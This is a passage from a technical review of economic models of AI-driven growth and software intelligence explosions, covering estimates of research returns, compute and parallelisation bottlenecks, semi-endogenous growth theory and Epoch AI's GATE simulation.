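| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, starting from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly running cost | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges excludes 1. More papers of the same kind may not narrow them much, because the underlying measurements of efficiency differ so much. Tadepalli pools four of these measurements. Using each one separately, with the same growth in staff, would give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4.

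Even a precise estimate of returns would apply only to the range of progress it was measured over. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether an explosion occurs depends on returns at every later level of technology. Returns above 1 today are therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof, and returns below 1 don't rule one out.

### While people still do some of the work

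Full automation has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Until the share is close to 100%, a 1% improvement in software adds less than 1% to effective research labour. If that improvement adds m%, the condition for acceleration becomes r × m > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the whole loop. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They find that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports by AI engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of that threshold. The gain has been increasing. In a note published by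 METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where two of the co-authors work, they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli's model drops the assumption of full automation. Some tasks always need people, but the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. An explosion requires the cost of running AI to fall fast enough, which is the r of 1.07 above. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks hold back growth.

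To estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and about 46% of its growth comes from software. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1, but the interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

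Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges. These ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree, so 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Running cost is the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Forethought's three loops

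Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration, because it estimates that r is around 1, possibly slightly higher. The newer estimates give little reason to change that probability much.

They arrive at odds of about 65% for chip technology by adjusting an initial r of 5. They assume human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research, which brings r down to 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might double r to 6. They then lower it to 4 because the easy gains are running out, and somewhat further because experts think the current type of chip is approaching its physical limits.

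For chip production, the figure is about 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so r is 1 before any improvement in the robots themselves. Scarce raw materials could lower r below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought adds the r values when loops run together. This raises the odds to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops. All these figures exclude the effects of regulation and other human choices to slow down. All three loops would also be weaker if extra intelligence did little for research.

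Forethought's estimated probability of acceleration is 40 percentage points higher with all three feedback loops than with software alone, because the AI sphere is then linked to chip research, factories and robots. These links also make the pace of acceleration depend on how long construction takes, so the most likely explosion is not the fastest one.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and in a closed sphere the supply of computers for this never grows. Ho and Whitfill write research input as

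F = L^(1−ε) K^ε

where L is research labour, K is computing for experiments and ε is about two thirds, the computing share from OpenAI's budget. If only L grows with the software, the condition for acceleration becomes (1 − ε)r > 1, so r has to exceed 3. The language model estimate of 1.89 shrinks to 0.63, and only the very top of its range still passes.

The size of this correction depends on whether better software also reduces the computing needed for a useful experiment. If a useful experiment always takes a fixed fraction of the computing in a frontier training run, better software doesn't increase the number of experiments a lab can run each year with a fixed stock of chips, and the full threefold cut applies. If experiments at today's level of capability remain informative, a lab with twice the efficiency can run twice as many of them, so K effectively grows along with A and the condition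 goes back to r > 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* leans towards the second case, because algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. After allowing for limited computing power, it treats an r between 0.5 and 2 as reasonable. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and AI might find better ways to do it.

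The empirical evidence is also inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing. The two are substitutes in one specification, but in the other, which assumes that experiments must keep up with the size of frontier models, they are such strong complements that extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips.

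Complementarity between labour and computing limits how fast software can progress, but the limit can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30, well above the tenfold rise in the worked example. Equal weights on labour and computing reproduce this limit, and with those weights an elasticity of 0.5 lowers it to a factor of 2.

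This objection has its greatest force inside a closed sphere. Outside one, the AI company can sell its products and buy more chips.

### Limits to working in parallel

Twenty million AI researchers are useful only if they can work on different things at the same time. The standard equation puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

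Trammell adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or tools, determines effective research input. If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise forever.

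One reply is that AI researchers are easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could produce a large one-time jump, but a jump only moves the limit. It also doesn't speed up experiments whose steps must run in sequence, since more computers allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a fixed research problem and seeing when the additional agents mostly duplicate work.

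Some steps in AI research must be done in sequence, which limits how much parallel work can speed it up. This limit applies even when AI research is modeled as separate from other science. Holding hardware fixed may make the limit more severe, since faster chips would shorten the sequential steps.

### Retraining takes time

A better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it. According to Chan and colleagues, some frontier training runs take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling takes less than three months, so from then on, improvements in the continuous equation come faster than such runs could deliver them.

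A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, keeps all the numbers from the example but has each generation of AI work at a constant pace for three months, with all its gains arriving in the next generation. After 18 months, software is about 18 times better than at the start, compared with about 1,900 times better in the continuous version, where it is weeks away from reaching infinity. The growth rate still rises tenfold, but after 27 months instead of 17.

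Companies could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given capability sooner. But Ord proves that growth can reach infinity only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation would be enough, but cutting it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original would not, however large the improvement in each generation.

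Ord thinks the generation time probably has a floor. AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this accounts for only a small part of AI's improvement at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. In the path Ord finds plausible, progress starts at today's exponential rate, speeds up as machines replace people, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

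Software efficiency may rise a long way before it levels off. Forethought estimates that it could still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, and the tenfold acceleration in the example uses fewer than three. Individual components can hit their limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite low-level code that already uses chips at 50% of their potential, so its efficiency can only double. If AI is good at improving some parts of the software but not others, the parts it improves least come to account for most of the cost, and the acceleration is short-lived.

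Like the limits to parallel work, retraining time would bind in a world with nothing but AI companies in it.

### What past progress took from outside

Other objections target the assumption that all else is fixed. The estimates of r come from years when labs were adding computers rapidly, and some of the measured software progress may have depended on that. Tadepalli cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else. The r of 0.1 comes from this breakdown.

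That figure is probably too pessimistic for a lab that stops growing at today's size, because the lab would keep its existing benefits of scale. It is unclear how many new ideas it would find if many of them only help on larger computers than it will ever own. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain. But it also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

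AI companies also use other people's research. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision, and say that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work. This outside research includes other branches of AI, so it is much broader than basic science. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the true r may be higher than their estimate from company data, because academic inputs have grown more slowly than the labs' and counting them would lower measured input growth.

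This correction doesn't raise the return in a closed loop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outside research has a weight of 30% in AI progress and grew by 5% a year, while the labs' own inputs grew at the 1.15 log points estimated for OpenAI. The return to all research is then 1.1/(0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.05), or 1.34, which would suggest explosive growth. But automating the labs increases only their own inputs, which have a weight of 70%, so the loop's return is 0.7 × 1.34 = 0.94, slightly less than the 0.96 from ignoring outside research. Ignoring it therefore makes little difference if it grew slowly, but if it had grown as fast as the labs' inputs, the loop's return would be only 0.67.

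Data is the remaining outside input to AI progress. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet text will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, and much of AI research works the same way. In fields such as biology, progress may be limited by slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

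The software loop could therefore keep running on data it produces while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow capability of improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow capability feeds back into AI research. It could accelerate sharply with little change in output, which would be a software explosion but not yet transformative AI.

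## Models with one stock of ideas for the whole economy

Software-only models leave out all research except AI research. An older simplification in economics treats every discovery, whether in soil science or machine learning, as an addition to a single stock of ideas, A, which raises productivity everywhere at once. These models have no separate sector for basic science or AI research. AI appears only as machines that take over tasks, so the modeller represents progress in AI by raising the automation share f.

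A model with one stock of ideas can't be used to measure how much science contributes to AI, because it represents both kinds of knowledge with the same variable. In the ideas production function, the amount researchers add each year is proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the stock of ideas. With β at about 3, the exponent is about −2, so when the stock is 1% larger, each researcher adds about 2% less to it. Taken literally, this means that a discovery about soil makes the next discovery about algorithms harder to find. In reality, it probably makes no difference or helps a little. Existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but the easy ideas also get used up. The exponent combines these two effects, and economy-wide data show only the net effect.

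The coupling is less complete for the date at which AI takes over tasks, because most of these models take the path of f as given. In those models, faster science makes the economy richer but doesn't change when AI arrives. Trammell and Korinek describe an exception, in which robots that can do any job can already be built at a fixed cost. Firms start building them once capital per worker is high enough for a robot to be worth more than another piece of ordinary equipment. That happens at a particular level of A, so a foundation that raises research productivity by 10% brings it forward by 2.4 years, just as it does for any other level of technology.

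### Automating research task by task

The best-known version is in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which divides research into many tasks. Machines do a share f of the tasks and S researchers do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is below 1, so the scarcest tasks are bottlenecks. Producing goods still takes people, and output is proportional to A times the number of workers.

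Suppose f rises once and then stays put. Researchers move to the tasks that remain, and as the economy grows, machines become so plentiful that only the researchers' tasks hold back progress. With λ = 1, the ideas production function approaches

dA/dt = A^(1−β) C S, where C = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−ε))

If ε is one half, automating half of research gives C = 4, which has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. With β = 3.1, the stock of ideas eventually ends up 56% larger than it would have been, and the growth rate returns to its old value.

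Growth stays higher only if automation continues. Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that C grows at a steady rate g_C. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the stock of ideas grows at

g = (g_C + n)/β

Even a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth in this way, by concentrating on ever fewer tasks.

The formula holds only if machines per researcher grow faster than C. Otherwise, machines become the scarce input. Aghion and colleagues note that this condition is met when β is below 1. A short extension of their equations shows that the condition is a tight limit at the economy's actual β. If the number of researchers grows with the population and β is 3.1, C can't grow faster than n/(β − 1), which is just under half the population growth rate, n. At that limit, productivity growth, g, is also n/(β − 1).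 With population growth of 1% a year, automating research raises productivity growth from 0.32% a year to at most 0.48% in the long run, however quickly machines take over the tasks. Full automation of research leads to the same ceiling, which Trammell and Korinek calculate as a rise from one third to one half of population growth.

### Conditions for an explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Type II is explosive growth in the strict sense.

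Automating all of production leads to Type I. Output becomes A times the stock of machines, and if ideas grow at the rate g, output grows at

g + sA − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Take invented values of s = 20%, δ = 5%, g = 1.3%, and A = 0.5, which means that a machine produces half its own cost each year. Output then grows at 6.3% a year. Fifty-three years later A has doubled, and growth is 16.3%. Research needs no automation for this to happen.

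Automating all of research while production still needs people leads to Type II growth if β is below 1. When λ = 1, this condition is the same as r > 1 in the software-only models, but here the feedback runs through spending. A discovery anywhere in the economy raises output, and the extra output buys more research machines.

An explosion may not require full automation of either. Suppose machines do a share α of production tasks and a share f of research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so that enough machines can compensate for any shortage of people. If output is proportional to A and λ is 1, growth is explosive when

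f × r > 1 − α

Trammell points out that the original proof needed correcting, but the result stands. Capital's share of income suggests that α is about one third today. At r = 0.32, an explosion would then require f to be above 2, but f can't be more than 1. Even if machines did all research, they would also have to do more than 68% of production. If the elasticity is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case, the scarce human tasks prevent an explosion until machines can do every task.

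Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same 68% by arguing from returns to scale. If AI can replace workers, an economy can copy both its factories and its workforce, and doubling these inputs should roughly double output. New ideas add to this, so output more than doubles. The conclusion holds even if copying works much less well, because with r = 0.32 the exponent on capital only has to exceed 0.68. They consider the argument moderately strong, since the same theory explains both the slow acceleration of growth before industrialization and the lack of acceleration since.

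They also argue that output can grow by 30% a year with no new ideas and technology fixed, if an economy invests a share s of its income and an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000 to build. They estimate that cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a guess at how much computing the brain does. At that cost, s has to be 20%, which is an ordinary investment rate. The calculation assumes that such AI already exists. Under that assumption, the growth forecast hardly depends on what happens in science, though science could still affect when the AI is built.

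### Production or research?

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. Natural resources don't change the conclusion about production much. Their share of income is below 5%, and if machines replace labour, capital's share rises from about 33% to 95%. Output growth equals productivity growth divided by one minus capital's share. With productivity growing at 1% a year and a constant population, output growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year.

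Automating research alone can still cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If the doubling continued and a tenth of the capacity went to research, then with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and initial productivity growth of 1.3% a year, productivity would be 14% higher after five years, compared with 6% for a constant number of human researchers, and would be growing at about 6% a year. If all the chips did research, it would be 60% higher and growing at 20% a year. These projections are not in their review, and they assume virtual researchers can fully replace human ones. Growth would slow once the number of workers limited chip production,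 unless the burst had already produced machines that could do the rest of production.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine how close to full automation the economy has to get. They rank tasks by the computing a machine needs to do them, and an automation index tracks how far up the ranking machines can go. Machines and people can become interchangeable at the margin well before machines can do every task. If one machine does the work of one person, this happens when the share of tasks machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. With nine machines per worker, the threshold is 90%. Above it, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so people go back to some of those tasks, wages fall to what a machine earns, and the economy grows by building more machines.

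In their simulations, full automation within 5 or 20 years makes growth about ten times faster than under business as usual. They also add an innovation sector and find that enough automation of innovation can produce a singularity, and that the technological progress raises both wages and the return on capital. In the main model, the automation index follows a preset path, much like Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), so scientific progress does not bring full automation any sooner.

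### Where the economy's β comes from

Nearly all the pessimism about automating research alone comes from one estimate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers, which it calculates as research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. If research productivity falls while the technology improves, β is the rate of that fall divided by the rate of improvement.

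Research effort in the US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth stayed flat or fell, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. The measure of research effort includes spending on software, books, music and films as well as research and development, so the resulting β is weak evidence about basic science.

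| Technology | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed companies | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which implies an economy-wide figure of about 3.1.

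Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips still have the lowest positive β because the technology improved by 35% a year, while economy-wide productivity grew by about 1.6%. Chip research therefore got only a little harder with each doubling of the technology.

Medicine doesn't fit the table because Bloom and colleagues measure its progress in years of life saved, so β would depend on the units. Research productivity in medicine hasn't always fallen, and in cancer research it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Afterwards, the years of life saved per clinical trial on breast cancer fell from around 16 per 100,000 people to less than one. A constant β could be a poor description of young fields, possibly including AI.

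AI could also change β. Aghion and colleagues consider two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier, and AI may be able to take in far more of what is already known. The other is that researchers have used up the easy discoveries, in which case AI faces the same shortage. Historical data can't separate these two causes, so a β measured on human researchers might be too high for AI.

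### What the average hides

In a model with one stock of ideas, AI research has the same low returns as research across the whole economy. At those returns (r = 0.32), doubling research input eventually improves AI by 25%. The improvement would be 2.3-fold with r = 1.2, Forethought's central estimate for AI software, and 32-fold with r = 5, the value for chips.

The explosion condition f × r > 1 − α shows how much depends on which value a modeller chooses:

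| Source of r | r | Share of research machines must do if they do a third of production | Share of production machines must do if they do all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.32 | impossible | 68% |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.6 | impossible | 40% |
| AI software | 1.2 | 56% | none |
| Chips | 5 | 13% | none |

The second row uses an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite. As research has employed a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has fallen, which makes the returns to research look worse than they are. AI would avoid this decline in ability, since a company can run as many copies of its best model as it has chips for. Correcting for the decline almost doubles r and lowers the requirement for production to 40%, not far above today's one third.

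The last two rows treat the entire economy as if it improved like software or chips, so they are not forecasts. Using 0.32 for AI makes the reverse mistake of treating AI as if it improved like the entire economy. A single stock also makes AI's discoveries too useful elsewhere, since a better training algorithm in such a model raises hairdressers' productivity as much as programmers'. A single-stock model that uses 0.32 therefore underestimates how fast AI can improve and overestimates how directly the improvement spreads. These errors push the growth forecast in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Modellers can avoid both by splitting the stock into sectors.

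In their last example, Aghion and colleagues give cognitive and physical tasks separate technologies. Cognitive technology improves itself, with no input from the rest of the economy, and reaches infinity in finite time. It also speeds up research on physical technology, which then explodes too. AI is therefore a separate sphere with one-way coupling to physical research. The explosion in output depends entirely on this coupling. Without it, or if natural laws cap physical technology, unlimited intelligence may add only modestly to output.

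### If ideas don't get harder to find

All these results use semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress slows unless research input keeps growing. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell warns that forecasters of AI's effects have relied on it almost exclusively, although many growth theorists prefer a rival theory. Trammell still thinks research productivity has declined mostly because ideas are getting harder to find.

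In second-wave theory, a constant number of researchers can improve a given product at a constant exponential rate forever. Population growth hasn't led to accelerating economic growth, in this theory, because additional researchers work on additional products. In Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, an early model of this kind, making innovation more profitable leads to a greater variety of solutions to similar problems instead of faster growth.

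Bloom and colleagues studied single crops and single companies partly to test this theory, and found that research productivity fell there too. The test wasn't decisive, because companies may abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with one that still has easy improvements left. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) builds a model on a similar idea, in which growth from greater variety depends on population growth, but growth from better products continues even with a constant population.

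In the single-stock models, a discovery in physics adds to the common pool of ideas and leaves fewer easy ideas to find. If each new product instead starts with its own supply of easy improvements, the same discovery could matter most by opening a new line of research, such as work on a new kind of chip. Science could then keep AI progress going without making existing AI research any more productive.

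The foundation's work would also be worth more. Under semi-endogenous theory, a permanent 10% gain in research productivity leaves technology about 3% ahead of where it would otherwise be. If a fixed research effort on each product sustains exponential growth, the same gain could permanently raise growth from 1.3% to 1.43% a year, which would put technology 14% ahead after a century and further ahead after that. This assumes the gain goes into improving products and doesn't just attract more companies to create new ones.

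Company incentives could prevent explosive growth even where the technology allows it. Aghion and colleagues model innovations in which machines do the first step and people do the second. With faster machines, rivals replace each new product sooner, so companies earn less from the human step and invest less in it. In the extreme case, growth tapers off.

Trammell found a problem with most second-wave models. If spreading researchers over more products holds growth back, concentrating them on fewer products should accelerate it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in consumption. It is hard to believe that every government and company has missed an opportunity that large.

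One response is to assume that extra researchers on the same product achieve very little, however many there are. The 2026 paper describes this as empirically questionable, but Trammell finds it fairly plausible, for the same reasons that parallel research is limited in software-only models. Full automation would then lead to double-exponential growth at most (Type I). The alternative is to accept that the economy has been this wasteful. Automated researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

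## GATE: AI tied to the economy through investment in computing

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, makes the timing of automation depend on spending, whereas in most single-stock models the modeller decides in advance when machines take over each task. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in March 2025 as a simulation that anyone can run online. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, AI trained with more computing power can do more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. The model has no sector for basic science or for research in general.

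### From money to computing power

The central quantity is effective computing power, C = Q × S. Q is the number of calculations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, and S measures how efficiently AI software uses those calculations, so doubling S raises C as much as doubling Q does.

Money can buy more chips or pay for research into better chips or better software. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware only improves the chips bought from then on. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks this difference is central to how investment behaves. Golub knew of no earlier model that included it.

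Both kinds of research follow the semi-endogenous ideas production function, each with its own stock of ideas:

g_H = θ_H R_H^λ H^(−β_H)

g_S = θ_S R_S^λ S^(−β_S)

H is hardware efficiency, the number of calculations per year that a dollar of chips provides. R_H and R_S are yearly research spending in dollars, and each θ is a constant that makes the model start at recent growth rates. Epoch AI also slows each kind of progress as it approaches a technical ceiling. The defaults are:

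| | Hardware | Software | General productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year | not modelled |
| Growth at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year | none |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 | – |
| β | 0.077 | 0.32 | – |
| Ceiling, relative to the start | 100,000 times | 10,000 times | – |

The low λ means that doubling a research budget speeds up research by only 10%. Epoch AI starts from a λ of 0.4 for extra research labour, based on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 because some of the extra money only pushes up prices. The returns to research per dollar are then about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. The model's documentation also lists the returns to research labour before the price adjustment, which are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software.

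In GATE, adding computing capacity quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, installing new capacity equal to all existing capacity within a year costs ten times as much per chip as a small order, and installing twice the existing capacity costs 39 times as much. About 30% of existing capacity wears out every year.

### From computing power to tasks

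Epoch AI ranks all economically useful tasks by how much computing it takes to train an AI system that can do them. Let X be the effective computing used in the largest training run, increased by a factor of about 300 because a system can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer. With the default values, the automation share is roughly

f = 0.1 + 0.15 × (log₁₀ X − 30.6)

for X between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5. Each tenfold increase in X therefore automates another 15% of tasks. X starts at about 10^28.2, so it has to grow about 200-fold before automation begins to rise and 200 million-fold before it is complete. Software can contribute at most a factor of 10,000. The remaining factor of 20,000 has to come from better chips, more chips, or using a larger share of them for training.

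The figure of 10^36.5 comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible. According to the documentation, the settings that matter most are this requirement, the range over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. The formula leaves out training data and treats physical tasks as if they needed only computing power and no robots.

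In GATE, automating a task also requires enough computing power to run the AI. Replacing one worker takes 10^15 effective calculations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The computing power available for running AI at the start, 10^28 calculations a year, could replace ten trillion workers at the easiest tasks but only ten thousand at the hardest.

### From tasks to output and back

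Output is

Y = A W^0.65 K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and W is effective labour, which combines the work of people and AI across all tasks. A is general productivity, and it never changes. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do are bottlenecks. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the rest, effective labour would be at most 2.5 times what people could supply alone. At 50% the limit would be 5.8 times.

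An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. The planner maximises the welfare of a typical household, discounting the future by 5% a year. Because the planner looks decades ahead, investment in AI can rise long before AI earns anything.

### What GATE changed from Davidson's model

GATE builds on a model that Davidson developed at Open Philanthropy, for which Epoch AI wrote the code. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years. In both models, effective computing power determines which tasks AI can do. Users of Davidson's model set how fast AI spending grows, while in GATE a planner chooses the spending,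 and adjustment costs penalise sudden increases.

GATE also leaves out a link that is important in Davidson's model, where AI systems take over research tasks and so directly increase the input to AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both GATE and Davidson's model as working this way, but the only research input in GATE's equations is money. A better AI system therefore speeds up AI research only by making the economy richer, and GATE lacks the direct feedback loop that is central to the software-only models.

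Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, confirm that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it. In the model, software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how income from automation pays for chip factories, but he considered its treatment of superhuman AI researchers a fatal weakness.

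### The headline runs

In the default run, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, here meaning more than 30% a year, begins when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected.

That conclusion depends partly on the production function. At 30% automation, effective labour can rise at most 2.5-fold. If capital keeps pace, that allows a total of about five years of 20% growth, so growth lasts only if automation continues. GATE also lets extra labour raise output without limit, even with a fixed amount of capital. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology improves. GATE's growth rates would probably be lower with a similar limit.

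In the default run, the economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The run also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of that work. Real investors may expect to keep less of the gain or doubt that full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation accounts for most of the gap between modeled and actual investment.

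Another version of GATE adds three obstacles. Investors act as if only a tenth of research spending counted, they see a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, and workers can't move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Growth still reaches 12% a year at 40% automation and exceeds 30% around full automation.

The research obstacle alone hardly changes AI investment in 2025. It doesn't affect chip purchases, and with λ at 0.14, cutting the research budget to a tenth still leaves progress at 72% of its original speed. Adding investors' doubts lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Doubts about what AI will be able to do reduce the budget far more than a fall of a few per cent in world output would.

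### What general productivity does to AI

GATE's equations contain no knowledge links. Hardware progress depends on hardware research spending and the current level of hardware, and software progress depends on software research spending and the current level of software. Neither equation includes the other technology or A. Better chips help software researchers run more experiments only by raising output, which increases the research budget.

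The AI sphere therefore depends on the rest of the economy for funding but not for knowledge. If general productivity (A) rises, output rises, and the planner has more to spend on chips and AI research. A higher A also makes each AI worker's output more valuable while chips cost the same, so the planner may give AI a larger share of output.

Potlogea and Ho describe no runs that vary A, but GATE's equations give a rough idea of how much A matters. In the single-stock model, the foundation's 10% gain in research productivity eventually raised the stock of ideas by 3%. Suppose that output in GATE is 3% higher from the start, that AI gets the same share of output, and that AI spending is otherwise flat for ten years.

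Hardware and software research then run 0.4% faster, which puts them 15 days ahead after a decade. The world also has nearly 3% more computing capacity. Effective computing power is growing by about 40% a year at that point, so the extra capacity saves about another month. In total, AI reaches a given level about six weeks earlier. If AI spending were growing quickly, computing power would grow more each month, so the extra 3% would save less time.

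Now suppose that the foundation's better methods also make hardware and software research 10% more productive, raising both θs by 10%. After ten years, both technologies are a year ahead. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that AI research benefits as much as the rest of science. But even if AI research got only an eighth of the benefit, the knowledge link would matter about as much as the money link. GATE sets the knowledge link to zero, so it could badly underestimate how much an acceleration in science would speed up AI. Some later models, which can be solved by hand, connect software, hardware and general research directly.

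GATE also omits the opposite link, from AI to general productivity. Its AI adds workers but never makes scientific discoveries that raise A. Epoch AI acknowledges that including progress in other technologies would speed up growth. Including it would also make the model much harder to solve, because growth would become explosive in the strict sense for many parameter values, and the planner would have to compare futures with infinite consumption.

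Without this link, growth tends to level off after full automation, when the economy expands by adding machines and AI workers at a roughly constant level of technology. Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict this period poorly. For example, the planner stops training AI once AI can do everything people do, as if more capable systems would have no use.

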